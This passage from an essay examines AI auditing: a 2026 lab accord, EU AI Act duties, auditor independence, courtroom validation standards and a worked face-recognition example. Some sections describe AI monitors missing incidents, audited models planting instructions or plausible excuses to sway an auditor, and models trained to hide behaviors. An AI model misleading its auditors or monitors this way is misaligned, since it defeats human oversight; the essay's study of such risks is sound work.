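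- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. They then agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. There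 is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells outside audits, adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also from within the industry, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both writers have a commercial interest in rules that favor established firms, but Desai is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

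The accord's third layer also sets no standard for the auditor's own tools. An auditor who uses an AI system to read a million transcripts doesn't have to show how often that system is wrong. The same gap exists when the control under review is a company's AI monitor. An auditor could confirm that the monitor runs on every transcript without measuring how many incidents it misses. A control that misses most incidents isn't "working" on a sensible reading, but the accord includes no method for measuring how many it misses.

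California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an outside audit.

### Explanation and evidence under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organizations base on the output of listed "high-risk" AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The listed systems include some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, so a European in Eric Loomis's position might have a claim.

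The right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. The article also sets no test of whether an explanation is accurate, which matters if the organization relies on a surrogate model.

The Act also classifies as high-risk any AI system intended for police or prosecutors to "evaluate the reliability of evidence" in criminal cases. A deepfake detector sold to police for that purpose would normally qualify. Its provider must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, keep records, allow for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. A second AI system that police used to check the detector's result would probably also be high-risk, so this provision comes closer than any of the other instruments to requiring validation of an AI auditor.

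But the provider of such a system generally assesses its own compliance, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. A defense lawyer who uses the same detector is not a law enforcement authority, so the category doesn't cover that use. The category also doesn't cover an AI auditor that searches a commercial chatbot for hidden behavior. The Act leaves admissibility to national courts.

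These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it has arguably applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

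Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators in many cases and calls for valid, reproducible evaluations. An AI auditor with an unknown error rate would have trouble meeting that standard, but the code has no rules specific to AI auditors and includes no method for validating them.

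### Who pays, who chooses and who can veto

A developer that dislikes its auditor can usually hire another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that prevent companies from choosing whichever auditor will give them a favorable result. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

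An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For two years, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, while other technicians rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. Rechecking may also be harder for AI, because auditors have no equivalent of a second smokestack reading for a hidden behavior.

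Shopping for an auditor can make clean reports much less reliable, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer hires three auditors and publishes only a clean report. If each auditor has a 42% chance of missing a hidden behavior, as AuditBench's auditor did with its best tool, and their errors are independent, at least one will miss it in 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%, of the systems that have one. If 10% of systems have a hidden behavior and there are no false alarms, a system with a published clean report has an 8.2% chance of having one. That chance would be 4.5% if the developer had committed to one auditor and published whatever it found.

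A right to veto publication creates the same problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review for METR. They made minor changes after the company gave feedback, but Anthropic redacted nothing and their conclusions stayed the same. That disclosure is valuable, but readers would not have seen it if Anthropic had blocked the review. The review was also fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it couldn't have caught anything the company had left out.

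METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September.

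Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Some operational dependence is hard to avoid when evaluators work inside the company, since Anthropic could end their access. Working inside still seems better than METR's earlier position, in which its team could read only what Anthropic had written.

The choice of tests matters as much as access. An auditor who runs only the developer's tests may confirm a result but learn nothing about situations those tests omit, such as the ambiguous exercises missing from Anthropic's audits. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and change the scope if they find something unexpected. Desai describes the opposite case, in which an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and customers mistake the favorable report for a broad endorsement.

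### When the auditor runs on the developer's model

An auditor can be financially independent and still use the developer's AI. If one Claude model audits another, the two may share blind spots, much as two DNA programs can share an error. The developer also controls how the auditing model behaves. Even without bad intent, the developer's safety training might make the model refuse to write the harmful requests that a test needs, or its next update might change how strictly the model grades.

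Using a rival's model would reduce these problems but create others. The developer may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, and the competitor has its own interest in the result. An auditor can keep the transcripts private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be less capable than the system it examines. The auditor could check whichever model it uses for favoritism by planting the same behaviors in models from several developers and comparing the detection rates.

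The problem is harder to see when an AI system determines what the human auditor reads. Brundage and colleagues mention protecting secrets by having an AI system summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share. If the developer supplies that system, the auditor is again relying on the company's account of its own records. A person with clearance could compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals. If 2% of the summaries left out something important, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

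The target system may also influence the auditor, because the auditor reads its output. That output could include an instruction to give a good grade, or a plausible excuse that persuades the auditor, as one did with Anthropic's monitor. AuditBench's targets had learned only not to admit to their behavior, so the benchmark did not measure how well the auditor would handle a target trained to mislead it. Detection rates measured on such passive targets may greatly overstate how often an auditor would catch a system that has a reason to hide something.

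### Confidentiality and cost

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The security concern is reasonable, because a full description of how a model defeated a safeguard could help someone else defeat it.

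Cotra replies that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. This resembles the objection to Carlson's tire testimony. An auditor can usually publish its error rates, the number of tests and the kinds of situation they covered without revealing a dangerous technique. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned an automated credit check under EU data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

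Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for the six that signed the accord. Desai warns that if audits become too expensive, smaller firms will go without them. Repeated tests, expert staff, secure access and validation of the auditor all cost money. But auditors could share much of the cost of validation, because the same set of models with planted behaviors can be used to test many auditors, provided that new behaviors replace those the auditors have already seen.

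## What to require when one AI system explains or contests another

There is no settled standard for a party who uses one AI system's findings to attack or defend another. A judge would have to borrow from earlier disputes over DNA software, risk scores and chatbots, in which courts asked for very different things.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who built the tool | Who tested it | What the opponent could see | Error rate |
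|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, *Lee* | Examiners, with a database search by AFIS | FBI-sponsored and federally funded researchers | The examiner's testimony | 0.17% and 4.2% false positives in two studies; none given for AFIS |
| FST, *Collins* and *Johnson* | New York City's laboratory | Mostly the laboratory, until the code came out | No working copy in *Collins*; source code in *Johnson* | About 0.03% false positives on the laboratory's samples |
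| TrueAllele, *Anderson* | Cybergenetics | Mostly Cybergenetics | A working copy, the algorithm and a change log | 0.005% false positives in one study |
| STRmix, *Gissantaner* | Developers in New Zealand | Developers, the Michigan laboratory and a few outsiders | Not disputed on appeal | About 1% false positives, mostly at low ratios |
| Copilot, *Weber* | Microsoft | The judge, with one question | No prompt or sources | Unknown |
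| COMPAS, *Loomis* | Northpointe | Journalists and academics, in Florida | His answers and scores | Measured in Florida, not in Wisconsin |
| Deepfake detectors | Companies and academics | Academics, on files from 2024 | Varies | Unknown for current fakes |
| AuditBench's auditor | The benchmark's researchers | The same researchers | No opponent | Missed 42% with its best tool; false alarms not measured |

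The DNA programs have far better evidence behind them than the tools a challenger might use against them. A judge who compared only test records would therefore accept TrueAllele's answer over an AI auditor's criticism of it. The criticism could still be right, but the challenger would have to support it another way, such as with a result that a person can check.

### Validation alone, or access to the code

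In *Anderson* and *Gissantaner*, the judges treated good test results as enough. This standard is fairly easy to apply, and it works even for systems nobody can explain. Courts still need a witness, though. Sutton thought it "imperative that qualified individuals explain how the program works", because most jurors and judges can't work it out for themselves.

The trial judge in *Gissantaner* appointed two experts, who both considered STRmix reliable in general but disagreed about whether it was reliable for this sample. According to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), she excluded the result mainly because the laboratory had not properly validated the program for a sample that complex. Sutton reversed her and wrote that disputes about the adequacy of testing are generally for cross-examination. That may be reasonable for a program with more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, but when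 an AI auditor has been tested on only one or two benchmarks, the adequacy of that testing is most of what the judge has to decide.

The judges in *Pickett* wanted the defense to have the code as well. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, had argued more broadly in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognize any trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A protective order can already stop the defense from sharing what it sees, and a defendant is rarely the developer's business competitor.

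An AI auditor has written instructions, a list of tools and a transcript of all its queries. An expert could read these in a few days and might notice, for example, that the auditor was instructed to find a fault. Access is therefore more useful for challenging an AI auditor than for challenging many of the systems it examines. The best objection to requiring access is that code review is expensive and may reveal little, especially about a neural network, but an expert can read these records without reviewing the code.

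### Interpretable models

Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin want courts to favor AI systems whose reasoning people can follow. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they argue that the government should bear a substantial burden of justifying any "black box" AI it uses in a criminal case. They reject the assumption that secret or complex systems are more accurate. Rudin's earlier research found that a few rules about age and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

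With such a model, a defendant could check his own result. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, could have recalculated his score and shown whether the mistake mattered.

Garrett and Rudin's argument is strong for risk scores, which use a short list of facts about a person, but weaker for faces and voices. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, point out that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and able to produce a suitable likelihood ratio. A strict rule requiring explainable models would exclude the most accurate face-recognition systems, and some of the human examiners who would replace them are less accurate and no easier to inspect. The rule would also exclude every AI auditor built on a language model. But Garrett and Rudin place the burden on the government, so a defendant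 could still use such an auditor.

### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers think people can be justified in trusting a system they don't understand. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and colleagues extended it to forensic comparison of faces and voices. They look for three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

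- technical, such as error rates, careful software development and test data that resemble the case
- scientific, meaning that existing knowledge gives some reason to think the task is possible
- social, such as peer review, professional standards, certification and debate among experts

In a 2016 study, Wu and Zhang reported that a program could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90% accuracy. Police had supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the web, so the program may have learned to distinguish two kinds of photograph. The study was badly validated, as a supporter of relying on validation alone could point out, but the lack of any sound theory linking faces to crime was a reason to distrust the 90% figure before anyone had found the flaw in the data.

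Durán and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence may be unavailable, that a few indicators may dominate the rest, and that there is no objective way to weigh them. A judge could therefore use their framework as a checklist, but couldn't derive a ruling from it. They also expect judges and jurors to rely mostly on the social evidence, because the technical evidence is hard to follow. Fingerprint examiners had plenty of social evidence in their favor long before anyone ran a large test of their accuracy. Courts should require technical evidence for an AI auditor before giving its popularity any weight.

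*Beyond transparency* (2025) favors measuring reliability by how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases rather than by its past performance. An auditor that has caught the same five planted behaviors a thousand times might still miss a sixth. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also calls evidence of reliability "defeasible", meaning open to revision, so a new failure can outweigh years of good results.

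On the reliabilist account in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, confidence that an AI system is trustworthy is justified only if it came from a reliable method of assessing the system. An AI auditor is one method of assessment, so someone has to assess the auditor too. If each auditor needed another AI system to assess it, this could go on forever. People can end the process by testing an auditor on cases whose answers they already know.

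### The three-part test for access

A challenger usually needs some access from the developer before any of these standards can help. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for cases where the developer demands a good reason for access, but the challenger can't give one without information the developer holds. They propose that judges resolve these disputes in three steps.

The judge first compares each side's models, data, documentation, usage records, expertise, computing power and software infrastructure. The request fails if the challenger can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

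Next, the judge identifies a baseline, the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The requested access must offer at least as much benefit for its risk as the baseline does:

requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

The benefit is roughly what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rejected job applicant says that a screening program discriminates by age. The baseline is letting the applicant run the program on matched applications, which has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, for a benefit-to-risk ratio of 10. A request for the full source code fails because its benefit is $1 million and its risk is $500,000, a ratio of 2. A request for anonymized records of past rankings passes, with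 a benefit of $150,000 and a risk of $10,000, a ratio of 15.

Finally, the developer can offer a substitute, such as a secure test computer or a neutral expert. The substitute must let the challenger prove the same thing and must not lower the ratio. A developer that cares most about secrecy can instead let the factfinder assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

The structure is sensible, but the figures in a real dispute would be nearly as speculative as these, and each side would exaggerate. The baseline also needs adapting for criminal cases, because a defendant has no claim of his own to prove. The natural equivalent is the least access that would let him test the evidence against him.

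The third step depends on Cen and colleagues' view that one kind of access can often replace another, but this holds only if the substitute can be used to answer the same question. Testing a working copy of FST would have shown how often it wrongly implicated people, but probably not that it contained the 0.97 rule. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring discrimination suit, Workday appears to have offered training data from one of its models. The plaintiffs needed records of how the software had scored real applicants to show whether it rejected some groups more often.

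Substitutes can also fail for practical reasons. Lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided. The search results on one computer then disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

### What an AI auditor should have to show

The main requirement is that the auditor be validated on similar targets with known answers. The court in *Russell* wanted this kind of validation for DNA mixtures. An auditor that finds hidden behavior in chatbots may be bad at finding errors in face recognition, so someone would have to build face-recognition systems with known faults and check whether the auditor finds them. By the 3/n rule, showing that it misses fewer than 5% would take about 60 faulty systems with no misses. Few defendants could pay for that, so a university, a public agency or the auditor's developer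 would have to do the testing.

The test should include systems without faults as well as faulty ones, because an auditor that reports a fault in every system will never miss one. AuditBench has this problem because all its targets had a hidden behavior. Supporting a claim that an auditor's false-alarm rate is below 5% would require adding about 60 systems without faults. Certifying that a system has no faults at all is hard, so the researchers would have to test for one specified fault at a time.

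The auditor should be independent of the target. *Pickett* supports this, because the judges there distrusted studies by a developer with a financial interest in the result. The auditor and target should also avoid sharing technology where possible, though this may mean using a weaker auditor.

A complete record of an audit should include the auditor's instructions, the exact version of each system, and every test and result, including tests that found nothing. The expert in *Weber* couldn't remember his prompt. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a 2024 visa case that Cen and colleagues describe, the immigration department deleted all the material from its processing software every day. The judge observed that this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order any change. Storing text costs little. Keeping an old model available to rerun can cost much more, and usually only its developer can do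 it.

The report should also state which systems, conditions and people it covers, even though this may deprive the party of its best argument. In a 2025 case, a federal judge excluded DNA evidence partly because six biological relatives had used the comforter in question, which made the testing unusually complex for that laboratory, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*.

Finally, a witness should be available to answer questions about the report. Solum reprints Jeffrey Bellin's example of an officer repeating ChatGPT's conclusion, which shows why a witness who has only read the output isn't enough. The witness should know why the auditor ran these tests and have rechecked some of them by hand. Such a witness may be the largest expense for an individual defendant, because few independent experts can do this work.

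These requirements should apply more strictly to some reports than to others. If an auditor reports that a program gives the wrong answer to a particular input, an expert can check by running the program on that input. Once the expert has confirmed the error, the auditor's error rate is no longer needed. Error rates matter most when the conclusion depends on the auditor's judgment, such as a claim that a model has a hidden goal.

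### Whether a defendant should meet the same standard

Rule 702 puts the burden on whoever offers the expert, so a defendant and a prosecutor formally face the same test, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. A wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrongful acquittal, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt while the defendant needn't prove anything. Prosecutors also have laboratories and cooperative vendors, whereas a defendant without access to a system can't easily validate a tool for testing it.

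The Constitution sometimes lets defendants present evidence that the rules would otherwise exclude. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a blanket ban on testimony refreshed by hypnosis, as applied to a defendant who wanted to testify in her own defense. But in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), it upheld a military ban on polygraph evidence, even when the accused offered it. The right to present evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a defendant can use the output of an unreliable machine.

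The case for holding both sides to one standard is that bad evidence misleads jurors whichever side offers it. A false alarm from an AI auditor could discredit a sound DNA result and free a dangerous person, or shift suspicion to someone innocent. A lower standard for the defense would also reward defendants who tried ten auditors and reported only the one that found something.

It is better to keep one standard of reliability but look closely at what the defendant is trying to show. Raising doubt about a system takes less evidence than proving that it has a fault. Suppose a developer says its system falsely matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, and a defense expert persuades the jury that the rate for people like the defendant has a 30% chance of being one in 500. The system probably doesn't have this fault, but the average false-match rate is now 0.7 × 1/10,000 + 0.3 × 1/500, or about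 one in 1,500. The match therefore carries roughly a seventh of the weight the developer claimed.

A defendant can also make the more modest claim that the developer never tested its system on people like him. He can support this with a careful reading of the developer's studies, without an AI auditor. If the claim is true, it counts against the prosecution, which has to show that its evidence is reliable.

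The draft rule on deepfakes that Furman sets out already distinguishes between raising a doubt about evidence and settling that doubt. A judge could treat an AI auditor's report much like a deepfake detector's flag, and consider it at a hearing on the prosecution's evidence even if the report isn't reliable enough to go before the jury.

### A face-recognition case

Defendants can be expected to start offering AI reports. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the government's theory. A report that challenges another AI system is harder to judge than an accounting report like this one.

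Suppose someone robs a pharmacy at night, and its camera records a dark-skinned man in poor light. A tip leads police to a suspect. They use a face-recognition system to compare a frame from the video with his driver's license photograph, and it reports a match. In the developer's studies, the system matched 90% of pairs of photographs that showed the same person and 0.1% of pairs that didn't. Few of the photographs in those studies showed dark-skinned people in poor light.

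There is reason to worry about that gap. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) cites an experiment by Maria Cuellar and colleagues in which leading systems misidentified darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people when images were degraded.

The defense asks to run the same version of the system. Under the three-part test this is the baseline request, so it passes, and the judge grants it with a protective order. An AI auditor then tests the system on 40 combinations of age, sex, skin tone and lighting, using photographs it has darkened artificially. Its report makes three claims:

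- The system falsely matched 24 of 2,000 pairs of different dark-skinned men in poor light, or 1.2%.
- It did so because it relies on skin tone when it can't see facial detail.
- The match with the defendant is therefore probably wrong.

The prosecutor objects that nobody knows the auditor's error rate, that darkened photographs aren't security video, and that anyone who checks 40 groups will find a bad result in one of them. The last objection is a good one, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each group, 40 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time.

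The defense expert, a computer scientist, answers by repeating the test without the auditor. She decides in advance to test only dark-skinned men in poor light, and photographs volunteers at night with the pharmacy's camera. The system falsely matches seven of 600 pairs, again about 1.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 2.4%. The range should be somewhat wider because some volunteers appear in several pairs, but a false match rate of 0.1% is still very hard to reconcile with the result.

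The judge should admit the expert's testimony about the error rate because it rests on enough data, she can explain the method, and the prosecutor can repeat the test. The auditor's unknown error rate matters little here because the auditor only suggested where to look.

The judge should exclude the claim about skin tone because it is the auditor's interpretation, and neither the auditor nor the expert tested it. One way to test it would be to change only the skin tone in a photograph.

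The court should also exclude the claim that this match is probably wrong, because it has the kind of analytical gap that concerned the Supreme Court in *Joiner*. At the developer's false-match rate of 0.1%, the match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001, or 900. At the expert's rate of 1.2%, the ratio is 75. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect is the robber at 1 to 100, the match raises the probability to 90% at the developer's rate but only 43% at the expert's. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10, the figures are 99% and 88%. The auditor had no information about the other evidence, so it couldn't determine which odds applied.

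The prosecutor shouldn't be allowed to tell the jury that the system is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The judge could exclude the match altogether, since the developer had barely tested the system on images like this one. The judge could also admit the match with the 1.2% figure instead, but I think that is defensible only because the defense has supplied the validation that the prosecution lacked.

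If the defense had offered the auditor's report without the expert's test, the jury should not have heard it. The judge could still have considered the report in deciding whether the prosecution had shown that the match was reliable.

### The same report before a regulator

A regulator that received the auditor's report could act without waiting for the expert. Twenty-four false matches in 2,000 pairs would justify ordering the developer to repeat the test, even if the finding later turned out to be wrong. The untested claim about skin tone would also be useful, because the developer's engineers could check it.

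A regulator would also care about the total harm. If police ran 20,000 comparisons a year between dark-skinned men and poorly lit pictures of someone else, a 1.2% rate would produce 240 false matches, compared with 20 at the advertised rate. The regulator could suspend the system's use on dim images or require a stricter threshold for a match, though a stricter threshold would also miss more guilty people.

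Outside a criminal trial, doubt about a system can be enough to justify action. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), which Singh and Devi also discuss, an English appeals court ruled against a police force's use of live face recognition, partly on equality grounds. The challenger hadn't proved that the software was biased, but the force had failed in its legal duty to take reasonable steps to find out.

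An oversight body can also examine far more cases than a defendant can. Cen and colleagues describe MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud, for a time without human involvement. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases, which no individual claimant could have done, and found an error rate of 93%. A federal appeals court later used that finding in its due process analysis.

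But a regulator needs to know the face-recognition auditor's miss rate, which the court could do without because it had to decide only about dark-skinned men in poor light. A regulator can't treat the other 39 groups as cleared just because the auditor reported no problem with them. If the auditor had tried only 100 pairs in one of those groups and found no false matches, the true false-match rate there could still be as high as 3%, more than twice the rate that prompted the complaint.
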